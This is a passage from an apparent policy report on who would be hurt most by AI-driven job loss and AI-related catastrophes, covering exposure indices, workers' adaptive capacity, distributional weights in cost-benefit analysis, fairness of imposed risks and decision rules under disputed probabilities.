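Ana has also managed budgets and dealt with customers, so other employers want her. Ben has only ever used one firm's payroll software. He loses $31,500 during nine months without work and another $13,500 from the lower wage over the next 15 months. Without unemployment benefit, his savings would run out in under two weeks. Ana could replace all her lost pay from savings and still have $9,500 left.

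A government that ranked workers by exposure would rank the two clerks equally, so it would have no reason to choose Ben if it could afford to help only one of them.

### From tasks to scores to jobs

The ILO's *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), a brief from the United Nations' labour agency, explains how researchers build an exposure index. They start with a list of the tasks in each job, usually from O*NET, a US government database that also rates each task's importance. They then judge whether AI could do each task. Some ask experts or workers, while others measure how closely the wording of AI patents matches a task's description. Eloundou and colleagues, whose 2024 index is now widely used, asked an AI model whether it could do each task at least as well as a person in half the time.

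A common version of their score gives a task one point if a language model could halve the time on its own, half a point if it would need extra software, and nothing otherwise. For a payroll clerk, with invented ratings, the sum might look like this:

| Task | Importance | Could AI halve the time? | Points | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate pay and deductions | 40% | Yes, on its own | 1 | 0.40 |
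| Reconcile records from different systems | 30% | Yes, with extra software | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Settle disputes with employees | 20% | No | 0 | 0 |
| Check identity documents in person | 10% | No | 0 | 0 |
| Exposure score | | | | 0.55 |

Researchers can then combine the scores of different jobs, weighting each job by how many people do it, to get a figure for women, a city or a whole country.

A score of 0.55 does not mean that a clerk has a 55% chance of losing her job, because the same score can lead to many job losses or none. Suppose AI does halve the time that clerks spend on 55% of their work, so they can do all of it in 72.5% of the hours. A firm with 100 clerks could then dismiss 27 of them. But if cheaper payroll services brought in 38% more business, the firm would need all 100.

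### Where the scores go wrong

Which workers look most at risk depends on the index used. In 2017 Frey and Osborne published a famous set of estimates of automation risk, based on machine-learning experts' judgements of whole occupations. At the time, most creative and analytical work seemed out of AI's reach. Their scores correlate with wages at −0.56, so low-paid workers looked most at risk. For Eloundou and colleagues' index the correlation is +0.42, and the most exposed people are well-paid professionals. A government that planned around the older index would have worried about repair workers and overlooked financial analysts.

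Estimates of which jobs are exposed to AI could be wrong again. Eloundou and colleagues rated tasks against GPT-4, a model from 2023, and AI agents can now finish long pieces of work that GPT-4 could not. Jobs that look safe on their index might look exposed if they were rated again today.

Task lists also describe work as people do it today. The ILO gives the example of typewriter mechanics, who lost their livelihood when offices replaced typewriters with computers, although no one ever built a machine to repair typewriters. An index based on tasks would have given the mechanics a low score even as their jobs disappeared. An index can also overstate the risk, because automating a task that AI could do may cost more than paying a low-wage worker to do it.

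Workers in related occupations could also be affected. Accountants who lose their jobs may apply for work in auditing or office administration, which pushes down wages there even if AI does not directly affect those jobs. The ILO notes that highly exposed occupations share skills with many others, so the effects could spread widely, whereas care work and manual crafts have fewer such links. It recommends that governments treat exposure as an early warning and check it against data on hiring, wages and actual use of AI.

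### Measuring the capacity to adapt

The most thorough attempt to measure adaptive capacity comes from Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*. They scored 356 occupations, which cover about 96% of American workers, on four characteristics:

- Savings, meaning the median worker's wealth without homes, vehicles or businesses, and after subtracting unsecured debt. Earlier research gives little sign that savings lead to a better-paid job, but they let people keep paying their bills. Danish households that lost a job cut their spending by only 30% of the lost income, largely by drawing on savings.
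- Transferable skills. An increase of 10 percentage points in transferability goes with an earnings loss that is 1% to 4% smaller.
- Location. People recover better where there are many employers nearby.
- Age. Americans aged 55 to 64 are 16 percentage points less likely to find work again after losing a job than those aged 35 to 44.

The skills measure compares each occupation with every possible destination and gives more weight to large and growing ones:

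Tᵢ = Σⱼ Eⱼ sᵢⱼ (1 + gⱼ) / Σⱼ Eⱼ (1 + gⱼ)

Here *E* is the number of jobs in the destination occupation, *s* is how similar the two occupations are, and *g* is the destination's projected growth. Suppose a clerk could move into bookkeeping, with a similarity of 0.9, or care coordination, with 0.4, and both have the same number of jobs now. If bookkeeping is expected to shrink by 10% and care coordination to grow by 20%, the clerk's transferability is (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1.2) / (0.9 + 1.2) = 0.61. Without the growth projections it would be 0.65, because bookkeeping, the closer match, would have the same weight as care coordination.

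Manning and Aguirre put the four measures on a common scale, average them with equal weights, and rank the occupations. Workers in more exposed occupations tend to have more capacity to adapt, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million have above-average adaptive capacity. The worrying group is the 6.1 million workers, 4.2% of the workforce studied, who are in both the most exposed quarter and the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity.

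Real occupations show the same pattern as Ana and Ben. Office clerks and financial analysts both have an exposure of 50%, but the analysts rank above 99% of workers for adaptive capacity and the clerks above only 22%. There are also about seven times as many clerks as analysts. Among the occupations that look vulnerable, interpreters and translators have the highest exposure, at 82%, and rank above 29% of workers for adaptive capacity.

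The vulnerable share of the workforce varies only modestly from place to place. In 90% of the metropolitan areas and smaller towns studied, it lies between 3.1% and 5.2%. It is highest in college towns and state capitals, such as Laramie in Wyoming and Springfield in Illinois, where universities and government offices employ many clerks, and low in San Jose and Seattle. A programme that sent money only to the towns with the highest shares would miss most vulnerable workers, because the largest numbers live in big cities.

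The index has weaknesses that would matter most in a severe scenario. It gives an average for each occupation, so Ana and Ben would receive the same score, and planners would need individual data to distinguish them. The scores also rank occupations relative to each other, so they would hardly change if a crash halved everyone's savings, even though everyone would be worse prepared. The evidence behind the index comes from times when most other employers were still hiring. Manning and Aguirre acknowledge that transformative AI could make skills redundant across many occupations at once. In the last stage of automation described earlier, when AI can do every essential task, workers would have no other jobs in which to use their transferable skills, though savings would still help until they ran out.

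### Women, the low-paid, the young and the old

Women make up 86% of the 6.1 million vulnerable workers (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, 2026). In March 2026 the ILO reported that women are also more exposed to generative AI than men in 88% of the countries studied, mainly because so many work as secretaries, receptionists and payroll clerks. Generative AI could affect 29% of occupations in which women predominate and 16% of those in which men do, with 16% and 3% respectively in the highest category of automation risk.

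Highly paid people have the most exposed jobs, but job losses are forecast to fall more heavily on lower-paid workers. In *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey report, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 11 million Americans (with a range of 6 million to 16 million) may have to leave declining occupations over the next decade. More than 70% of the declining employment is in the two lowest-paid fifths of the workforce, while about 60% of the growth is in the two highest-paid. Only one in seven of those who have to move could do so with little or no retraining. Low-paid workers bear most of the disruption even in this fairly optimistic forecast, in which the economy creates more jobs than automation replaces.

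Older and younger workers are vulnerable in different ways. Older workers lose more when they lose a job, which is why Manning and Aguirre treat a high share of workers over 55 as a sign that an occupation is more vulnerable. Younger people recover faster, but a poor start can reduce their pay for years. An index of displacement could miss this harm entirely, because it would not count young people who were never hired.

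### What had happened by late 2026

Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace one in 11 workers (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). Anthropic outlined three levels of disruption for the United States, with losses that could reach a fifth of white-collar jobs within four years (Jassem, 2026, *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*).

Nothing on that scale has happened yet. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the best evidence, using records from the payroll company ADP that cover between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, total employment at the firms in the data grew by about 6%, and even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI it grew by about 4%.

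The exception is people aged 22 to 25. Their employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Their employment in exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the less exposed ones. A year earlier, the gap was 15%. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers. The decline comes mostly from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks, not in those where they use it as an assistant.

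That last detail is the best reason to suspect AI, because higher interest rates would not affect such occupations in particular. The gap also remains after excluding technology firms, but it shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for the education each occupation requires, and it is larger in their data than in national surveys. Exposed and unexposed occupations had also diverged at times before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators and do not claim that AI caused the gap.

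In *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* (November 2026), the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit that helps workers adapt to AI, give a larger figure based on weaker evidence. They calculated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it should, and they argue that most of the missing workers were never hired. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

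The researchers got the 1.5 million by extending the 2005 to 2019 trend to the present, which gives about 33.4 million jobs, and subtracting the actual 31.9 million. The result therefore depends on what would have happened without AI, which nobody observed. There would be no gap if, even without AI, white-collar employment would have grown about two-thirds of a percentage point a year more slowly after 2019 than the earlier trend. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible reasons for slower growth.

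They also found that in industries that use AI heavily, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, with almost no change in the wider economy. This is closer to a test of AI's effect, but the average includes the boom years. Technology firms, which use AI heavily now, hired very rapidly in 2021. If they were unusually willing to take on beginners then, some of the fall in the share would have happened anyway. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that RAISE US began with more than $500 million to spend on training and counts Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic among its partners. The group therefore has an interest in finding a problem that training can solve, though this is no reason to think that the figures are wrong.

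Researchers disagree about whether AI is affecting employment or wages. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms were adjusting employment rather than base pay. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), written for the investment firm Apollo, instead found a 6.7% fall in real wage growth in highly exposed occupations after 2023 and no detectable effect on employment. The fall was 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter and insignificant for top earners. The paper estimates the total loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

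The employment findings are compatible, since employment can fall among young workers without showing in the figure for a whole occupation. The wage findings are harder to reconcile. Having fewer junior staff should raise an occupation's average pay, so the loss of young workers cannot explain why Edlich and Slok saw it weaken. One possible explanation is that the ADP data over-represent large firms. Another is that low wages rose unusually fast during the staff shortages of 2021 and 2022, so their growth was likely to slow afterwards with or without AI.

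Announced layoffs are a poor guide to who would be hit hardest. American companies have blamed AI for 208,000 job cuts since May 2023, including only about 1,200 in October 2026 (Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). US employers normally lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people every month. A company may also blame AI when the real reason is falling sales, or not mention AI when it is the real reason. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the cuts with 319,000 new construction jobs building data centres. A graphic designer who loses her job is unlikely to become an electrician at a building site in another state, even if the overall balance looks positive.

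Older workers seem to fare worst after being laid off. In October, Goldman Sachs found that people aged 35 and over were hit hardest and that finding a job took about five weeks longer (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*). A single retraining scheme may therefore suit neither young people, who may need help getting a first job, nor older workers, who may need help after losing one.

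*The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman's economist Joseph Briggs found companies have historically saved automation layoffs for recessions, and that the bank expects the present market, with little hiring and little firing, to continue for one more year. If AI layoffs follow the historical pattern, they would come when other employers were also cutting staff, house prices might be falling and tax revenue would be low. The same exposure would then do much more damage, and planners who had measured sensitivity in a good year would have underestimated it.

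### Countries

The International Labour Organization estimates that generative AI could affect 41% of jobs in high-income countries and 11% in low-income ones. In 2024 the International Monetary Fund, using a broader definition, put the figures at about 60% and 26%. The levels are not comparable, but both organisations find that rich countries are more exposed because more of their people work in offices.

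A country's exposure to AI is not enough to determine how much help it would need. Switzerland is more exposed than Malawi, but it can borrow cheaply and pay generous unemployment benefits. A poor country may have few office jobs to lose, but those jobs are often among its best, and a single salary may support a large family.

The IMF's AI Preparedness Index is meant to measure what exposure leaves out. It scores countries on digital infrastructure, skills and labour market policies, innovation and openness to trade, and regulation. Rich countries score highest. The index helps show which countries could adopt AI quickly, but it combines the ability to adopt AI with the ability to protect people from it. Fast internet might raise a country's score even if most of its clerks had no right to unemployment benefit. For worst-case planning, it would be better to score the two abilities separately.

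Actual use of AI is uneven too. Microsoft estimated that in the second half of 2025 about 25% of working-age people in the global North used generative AI, compared with 14% in the global South. *The Next Great Divergence* (2025), a United Nations Development Programme report, forecasts that such differences could reverse the long trend of poorer countries catching up with richer ones. Countries that adopt AI late may miss productivity gains, but they may also buy better and cheaper systems and learn from earlier adopters' mistakes.

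Among poorer countries, those that sell office work abroad are the most exposed to AI. More than 40% of women's employment in the Philippines is exposed, and call centres and other outsourced services are among the country's main sources of foreign income. Suppose a hypothetical country earns $8 billion a year from such work and its government collects a fifth of that in tax. If foreign clients give half the work to AI, the country loses $4 billion in exports and its government loses $800 million in tax at a time when many people need support. If the clients save $3 billion after paying for the AI, and their governments tax profits at 25%, those governments gain up to $750 million.

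When a bank in a rich country replaces its own clerks with AI, the government can tax the extra profit to help them. The invented country can't tax the extra profit when foreign companies replace its workers, and it also earns less foreign currency to buy AI services, fuel and medicine. No one has yet measured these national losses from AI, so this part of the analysis relies on reasoning about how trade and taxes work.

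Poorer countries might gain more from AI than rich ones in fields where they have few experts. An AI that gives medical advice competes with doctors in a city that has plenty of them, but it may offer advice that nobody could get before in a district with one nurse and no doctor. OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, tested an AI assistant over nearly 40,000 patient visits in 2025. Clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, although the trial did not establish that patients recovered better. These gains depend on electricity, internet access and models that work in local languages. The poorest districts often lack all three, so a country's poorest people could gain nothing even if the country gained on average.

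### Who would suffer most in a catastrophe

The same three questions apply to an engineered pandemic, an infrastructure collapse or a wave of cyberattacks. Planners have to infer the answers from past disasters that had other causes.

The 1918 influenza pandemic is the best-documented precedent for a very deadly disease. In *The Lancet* in 2006, the health researcher Christopher Murray and colleagues compared death records across countries and found that death rates varied more than thirtyfold. Income explained much of the variation. They estimated that a similar virus in 2004 would have killed about 62 million people, 96% of them in developing countries.

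The claim that an engineered disease would follow the same pattern is an inference, and it is stronger for some parts of the pattern than for others. Poorer countries would very probably have fewer hospital beds and receive vaccines later. People who cannot work from home would be exposed to the virus more often. These are largely Myerson's "caretakers", whose physical jobs are comparatively safe from today's AI, so a list of people vulnerable to automation would be a poor way to identify who needs protective equipment. The effect of age is much harder to predict. Covid-19 mainly killed the old, but the 1918 virus killed unusually many young adults, and an attacker might choose or create a pathogen with yet another age pattern.

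The impacts would also become less unequal as the disaster approached the very worst case. Wealthier people can pay for treatment when it exists, but if nobody could treat or contain a disease, their money would only let them isolate for a while, and in an extinction everyone would die. Unequal impacts therefore matter most in catastrophes that many people survive.

When infrastructure fails, much of the harm comes later. Hurricane Maria destroyed Puerto Rico's power grid in September 2017, and some people waited months for electricity. Researchers at George Washington University (2018) estimated that 2,975 more people than normal died by the following February. Deaths stayed above normal longest in the poorest municipalities and among older men. If an AI failure or attack shut down a grid, people who depended on refrigerated medicine or electric medical equipment would probably again be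 in the greatest danger, especially if they could not afford a generator. A blackout alone would leave roads and houses intact, so the Puerto Rican figures may overstate how many people would die.

Rich countries are more exposed to cyberattacks because they run more of their essential services on computers, but they also have more capacity to recover. A village that uses cash and a hand pump can carry on during an attack. But a poor country that has moved its payments onto mobile phones may have neither a backup nor enough specialists to restore the system.

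Computer failures often harm people other than the computers' owners. WannaCry, a malicious program that spread around the world in May 2017, disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England and led to thousands of cancelled appointments. Britain's National Audit Office found that all the infected organisations had been running unpatched or outdated software. Similar attacks seem likely to do most harm to patients who depend on a public hospital with old equipment and cannot pay to go elsewhere. Investigators counted the hospitals and appointments affected but did not record the incomes of the patients whose appointments were cancelled. Health services could begin collecting that information after ordinary computer failures.

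## Counting unequal harms in a risk assessment

Once planners know who would be harmed most, they have to decide how much that should affect their choice of policy. Governments usually compare policies by cost-benefit analysis, in which analysts convert every effect into money and subtract the costs from the benefits. The result doesn't depend on who gains or loses.

### What the standard sum leaves out

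Suppose a policy to speed up automation would give $10 billion a year to people who earn $100,000 and take $2 billion a year from people who earn $25,000. Adding these in the standard way gives a net gain of $8 billion. The total would be the same if the richer group lost the $2 billion and the poorer group gained the $10 billion.

Defenders of the standard sum argue that the winners could repay the losers and still be $8 billion better off. They add that a country that wants more equality can use taxes and benefits, which are usually a cheaper way to redistribute than designing every regulation to favour the poor. This is a good argument when different people lose from different policies, because most people then gain more than they lose over time. It is weaker when the same people lose repeatedly, or when the winners live abroad and the government cannot tax them.

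The sum can also make poor people's deaths look less serious. To put a price on safety, economists estimate what people would pay for a small reduction in risk. If 10,000 people in a district where everyone earns $50,000 would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, they would pay $10 million in total to prevent one expected death. The same number of people in a district where everyone earns $10,000 might pay only $200 each, because they have less to spend, so preventing a death there would seem to be worth $2 million. An analyst who used these values to decide which district should get a backup for its AI-run water supply would treat five deaths in the poorer district as equal to one in the richer district.

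A report for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change caused an outcry in the 1990s because it included economists' estimates that valued a death in a poor country at a tenth or less of a death in a rich one. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's manual for appraising public spending and regulation, avoids such differences within Britain by using average values from representative samples of the population.

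Using an average value can make poor people worse off if they have to pay for the protection themselves. A safety rule that cost each resident of the poor district $600 would pass a test based on the $1,000 average, even though the residents value the protection at only $200. The average works best when taxpayers or an AI company would pay.

### Deriving the weight

An extra dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one, as McKenney, in *Updating Circular A-4*, explains. A distributional weight puts a number on the difference. The usual method, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025), starts from a simple mathematical model of how income affects wellbeing. In this model, the benefit of one more dollar to someone with income *y* is proportional to

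1 / y^η

where η is the power that determines how quickly extra money loses its value. Dividing by the benefit of a dollar to someone with the average income, ȳ, gives the weight:

w = (ȳ / y)^η

For an average income of $50,000, a dollar counts as follows:

| Income | Power 1 | Power 1.3 | Power 1.4 | Power 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 5 | 8.1 | 9.5 | 25 |
| $50,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $100,000 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

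At power 1, losing 1% of income counts as equally bad for everyone. The person on $10,000 loses $100 at a weight of 5, and the person on $100,000 loses $1,000 at a weight of 0.5, so both losses count as $500. At power 2, a 1% loss counts as ten times worse for the person on $10,000 than for the person on $100,000. At power 0, everyone has a weight of 1, so the result is the standard sum.

In the automation example, the $8 billion gain shrinks to $1 billion at power 1. It becomes a loss of about $0.9 billion at power 1.3 and $5.5 billion at power 2. The policy breaks even at a power of about 1.16. British officials call this kind of figure a switching value. It can prevent a lot of argument, because two ministers who prefer powers of 1.3 and 2 can both reject the policy without settling which power is right.

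Economists estimate the power from how people save, buy insurance or rate their satisfaction with life. But people disagree about it partly for moral reasons, because some choose a higher power out of aversion to inequality.

Weights can also correct valuations that put a lower price on poorer people's lives. A weight of 5 raises the $200 that a resident of the poor district would pay to $1,000, the same as for someone on an average income. An analyst who already gives every life the same value should not also apply the weight, because each death in the poor district would then count as five.

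### The British and American rules

Under Britain's current rules, updated in February 2026, analysts calculate a group's weight by dividing the national median income by the group's median income, after adjusting for household size and make-up, and raising the result to the power of 1.3. They don't have to calculate weights for every proposal, but when they do, they must show the unweighted figures too. The UK government expects the fullest analysis when redistribution is an aim of the policy or its effects on different groups are highly significant.

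Circular A-4 is the White House's guidance to US federal agencies on analysing regulations. In November 2023, the Biden administration revised it to let agencies use weights with a power of 1.4. Viscusi (2024) criticises this figure in *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function*. On 31 January 2025, President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke the revision and restore the 2003 version (*Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, 2025), which it did in February. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the revision had applied to all proposed rules and some final ones since March 2024, but to other final rules only since the start of 2025. Under the 2003 version, agencies should describe who gains and who loses separately from the main sum, without weights.

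An American agency would therefore report that the automation policy produces a gain of $8 billion, with a note about low-paid workers, while a British department could report both that gain and a weighted loss.

Even before Trump's order, some economists opposed the weights. Viscusi, an official reviewer of the draft, recommended abandoning them. Blomquist, in *Advice on Guidance*, wanted the main estimate to use conventional market values, with the effects on different groups shown alongside so that decision-makers could see the trade-off. Britain's requirement to publish both figures largely meets this concern.

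Weighting also requires analysts to know who ultimately pays for a rule, which can be hard to determine. A rule that costs an AI company $1 billion might reduce its profits, raise its customers' prices or lower its workers' pay, and each possibility calls for different weights. *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025) examines such modelling and data problems in the 2023 revision. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth nonetheless considers weighting feasible for many federal agencies.

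The unweighted sum is least useful for judging compensation. It gives a net benefit of zero for moving $1,000 from someone on $100,000 to someone on $10,000, and administrative costs make the result negative. A fund for workers who lost their jobs to AI would fail this test however badly they needed the money. At power 1, the same transfer is worth $4,500 before those costs. In November 2026, Leiserson and Bryant of the Tax Law Center argued that tax and benefit rules should be exempt from the White House's cost-benefit requirements, as reported by Speck (2026), in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*.

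### Weights in an economy that AI transforms

The weight formula is accurate only for small changes. Suppose someone on $50,000 loses 90% of their income. With a weight of 1, the $45,000 loss counts as $45,000. But each dollar lost makes the next one more painful, and recalculating the weight as income falls gives 50,000 × ln(10), or about $115,000, even at power 1. Analysts who used the simple formula for mass unemployment would miss more than half the harm.

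They would make a similar mistake if they used incomes from before the shock. Financial analysts are highly exposed to AI and well paid, so their losses would get a low weight. Some analysts might end up poor, and the weights should reflect that.

Under Britain's appraisal rules, officials must normally assume that anyone who fills a new job has left another one, so a scheme that creates 10,000 jobs is counted as adding none to the national total. This is sensible when most people who want work have it, but in a severe slump, with millions unemployed, it would make a job programme look nearly worthless. Exceptions require compelling evidence and the approval of a department's chief economist. A government preparing for transformative AI could decide in advance what evidence would justify an exception.

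Whom analysts include can matter more than any weight they apply. British appraisals measure the value of a policy to residents of the United Kingdom, so they exclude a call-centre worker in Manila who loses her job to a British company's AI. If analysts included her and she earned $5,000, each dollar she lost would count as much as $10 lost by someone on an average income of $50,000 at power 1, and as much as $100 at power 2.

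### Three views of a fair distribution

Weights do not determine what a fair distribution is. In the invented example below, three groups of equal size have different levels of wellbeing under three policies, measured on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Policy | Clerks | Engineers | Owners | Total | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automate quickly | 1 | 7 | 10 | 18 | 6.8 |
| Automate and share some of the gains | 3 | 6 | 8 | 17 | 7.0 |
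| Automate very slowly | 4 | 4 | 5 | 13 | 6.2 |

Utilitarians want the greatest total wellbeing, so they would automate quickly. They can support distributional weights on money, because a dollar usually does more good for a poor person. But the figures in the table are already in units of wellbeing, so they would not weight them. The economist John Harsanyi defended utilitarianism by imagining someone who chooses with an equal chance of ending up in anyone's position. That person would expect a wellbeing of 6 from quick automation, 5.7 from sharing and 4.3 from going slowly. The clerks could reply that they are in fact clerks, and that the owners' extra wellbeing does not help them.

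Prioritarians, whose view Derek Parfit made famous, think that improving a person's life matters more the worse that life is. One way to express this is to take square roots before summing. Raising someone from 1 to 2 then adds 0.41 to the sum, while raising someone from 9 to 10 adds only 0.16. On this measure, sharing the gains is best. Prioritarians do not object to inequality in itself, so they see nothing good in making the owners worse off if nobody else benefits. Their main difficulty is deciding how much priority to give the worse off. With a strong enough priority for the clerks, they too would automate very slowly.

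John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), argued that inequalities in income and wealth are just only if they work to the greatest benefit of the worst-off group. On the table's figures, this means automating very slowly, because the worst-off group gets 4 instead of 3 or 1. This is an expensive choice, since the owners give up three points compared with sharing so that the clerks can gain one. It is also only a rough version of Rawls's view. He was judging a society's basic institutions over people's whole lives, and he measured advantage by things such as income and opportunities, not by wellbeing. (Judging a policy by its worst possible future, instead of its worst-off group, is a separate rule for decisions under uncertainty.)

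Rawls also gave equal basic liberties priority over economic gains. He would therefore consider a society unjust if AI made even its poorest members rich but citizens lost their political rights. A planner who used only distributional weights would overlook the loss of rights, because the weights apply only to money.

### Fair outcomes and fair chances

Distributing a risk is different from distributing income, because people can have equal chances and still meet very different fates. Here are four ways in which 100 people could face one expected death:

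| Arrangement | Each person's chance of dying | Number of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| One known person is certain to die | 100% for one person, 0% for the rest | 1 |
| A lottery picks the person who dies | 1% | 1 |
| Everyone faces a separate 1% risk | 1% | 0 (37%), 1 (37%) or more (26%) |
| Everyone faces the same disaster together | 1% | 0 (99%) or 100 (1%) |

Many people think choosing who dies by lottery is fairer than picking a victim, although one person dies either way. The economist Peter Diamond used this kind of example against Harsanyi in 1967. If only outcomes matter, a lottery has no advantage, but the person who would otherwise be certain to die has good reason to want one. The opposing view is that a fair lottery does little for the loser, who still dies.

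People might accept money to face a 1% risk of death, but hardly anyone would accept it to face certain death. The UK government's value for a prevented death applies to small changes in risk, and the government tells officials not to use it in emergencies or rescues.

A risk can look fairer than it is because nobody has investigated it. Suppose an engineered virus would kill only the one person in 100 who has a particular gene. Before anyone tests for the gene, each person would reasonably estimate their risk at 1%, as if the victims would be chosen by lottery. But the gene already determines who would die, and a test could identify who needs protection. Job losses can also look fairer than they are, because an average for all payroll clerks hides the difference between Ana and Ben.

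The last row of the table is the most troubling for anyone who judges risks by fairness alone. It is the only arrangement that could leave nobody alive, but everyone has the same chance and the same outcome, so there is no inequality to object to.

### Risks that other people impose

People can object even to an evenly spread danger because others chose it for them. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström writes that Amodei, as head of Anthropic, has more influence than almost anyone over whether Häggström, who is 58, survives to 65. The training delay Amodei announced in November may make Häggström safer, but Häggström had no more say in that decision than in the race to build the technology.

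*Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) describes a milder version of this problem. When developers train medical AI on personal records, the people whose privacy is at risk are often not the patients who receive better care. The paper compares this to past medical research on vulnerable people who had no meaningful choice. Its subject is privacy, but the objection is stronger when people could die, since nobody can withdraw from a global catastrophe.

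Requiring everyone's consent to a risk would be impossible, because a single refusal could stop any road, vaccine factory or power station. Drivers put pedestrians at risk without asking them. Most people accept such risks because they also benefit from roads and electricity, and because laws limit the danger.

The strongest reply to Häggström is that he too might gain enormously. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, ageing. He considers only people alive now and concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In his simplest model, launching superintelligence raises life expectancy as long as the risk of everyone dying is below about 97%. He does not regard a 97% risk as acceptable, and his later models add factors such as safety research and the distribution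 of the benefits.

The surgery comparison works only if the patient would receive the benefit and there is no safer operation. A patient who agreed to surgery could still complain if the surgeon rushed to finish before a rival. Likewise, if a few more years of safety research would greatly reduce the danger, people could want superintelligence and still object to how fast companies are building it.

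### When nobody is left

Distributional weights help planners compare losses among people who keep different amounts, so they are of little use for extinction, in which everyone loses everything. Taxing the winners to compensate the losers is also impossible.

People could still differ in what they stood to gain by taking the risk. Suppose superintelligence either kills everyone immediately or gives each person extra years of life. For someone who would otherwise live another *L* years and would gain *G* more, the gamble raises life expectancy if the chance of death is below

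G / (L + G)

If everyone who survived gained 30 years, the limits would be:

| Person | Years left without superintelligence | Highest risk that does not shorten life expectancy |
|---|---|---|
| Very ill or very old adult | 5 | 86% |
| Middle-aged adult | 40 | 43% |
| Child | 75 | 29% |
| Child whose family could not get the treatment | 75 | 0% |

A 35% risk would be a good bet for the two adults and a bad one for both children, though all four would die in the same disaster. Bostrom finds that giving priority to the worse off makes the best launch date earlier. This makes sense if the worse off are people who have little time left and would receive the treatment. If only rich people could get it, the same priority would favour waiting. The last child in the table has no reason to accept any risk unless someone guarantees her, before the launch, a share of the benefits.

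These calculations leave out everyone not yet born. Extinction would prevent all the lives that might have followed, so if future people count, a risk that looked worthwhile to everyone alive today could still be far too high.

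## Choosing a policy when the probabilities are disputed

A government whose advisers disagree about the odds still has to choose a policy, because postponing a decision is also a choice. Decision theorists have several rules for making that choice, but different rules can lead to opposite policies from the same figures, so a minister who adopts one has already made much of the decision.

### Three rules and one table

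Suppose a government has three possible responses to AI. It can wait, prepare adaptively with a small programme that officials expand if trouble appears, or prepare heavily by building large reserves and slowing automation straight away. The table shows what each policy would cost, in billions of dollars.

| Policy | Mild disruption | Large disruption | Severe disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | −20 | −100 |
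| Prepare adaptively | −3 | −8 | −40 |
| Prepare heavily | −18 | −12 | −25 |

Suppose one adviser puts the probabilities of the three futures at 90%, 8% and 2%. The expected loss is then $3.6 billion from waiting, $4.1 billion from adaptive preparation and $17.7 billion from heavy preparation, so the government should wait. A second adviser, whose probability for the severe case is only three percentage points higher, puts them at 85%, 10% and 5%. The expected loss is then $7.0 billion from waiting and $5.4 billion from adaptive preparation, so the government should prepare adaptively.

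Minimax regret is a rule for choosing a policy without using probabilities. A policy's regret in a given future is the gap between its outcome and that of the best available policy. For example, if disruption is severe, a government that waited loses $100 billion when it could have lost $25 billion, so its regret is $75 billion. Under this rule, the government chooses the policy with the smallest maximum regret across the futures considered.

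| Policy | Regret if mild | Regret if large | Regret if severe | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 12 | 75 | 75 |
| Prepare adaptively | 3 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Prepare heavily | 18 | 4 | 0 | 18 |

Adaptive preparation is narrowly the best policy. A third rule, maximin, applies Rawls's test to futures instead of groups of people. The government compares the worst result of each policy and chooses the least bad. Under this rule it should prepare heavily, because the worst result would be a loss of $25 billion, compared with $40 billion and $100 billion for the other two policies.

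Maximin ignores how likely each outcome is, so the government would prepare heavily even if the chance of severe disruption were one in a million. It would spend $18 billion, almost certainly for nothing. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a survey of models that combine climate and the economy, describes maximin as often too conservative.

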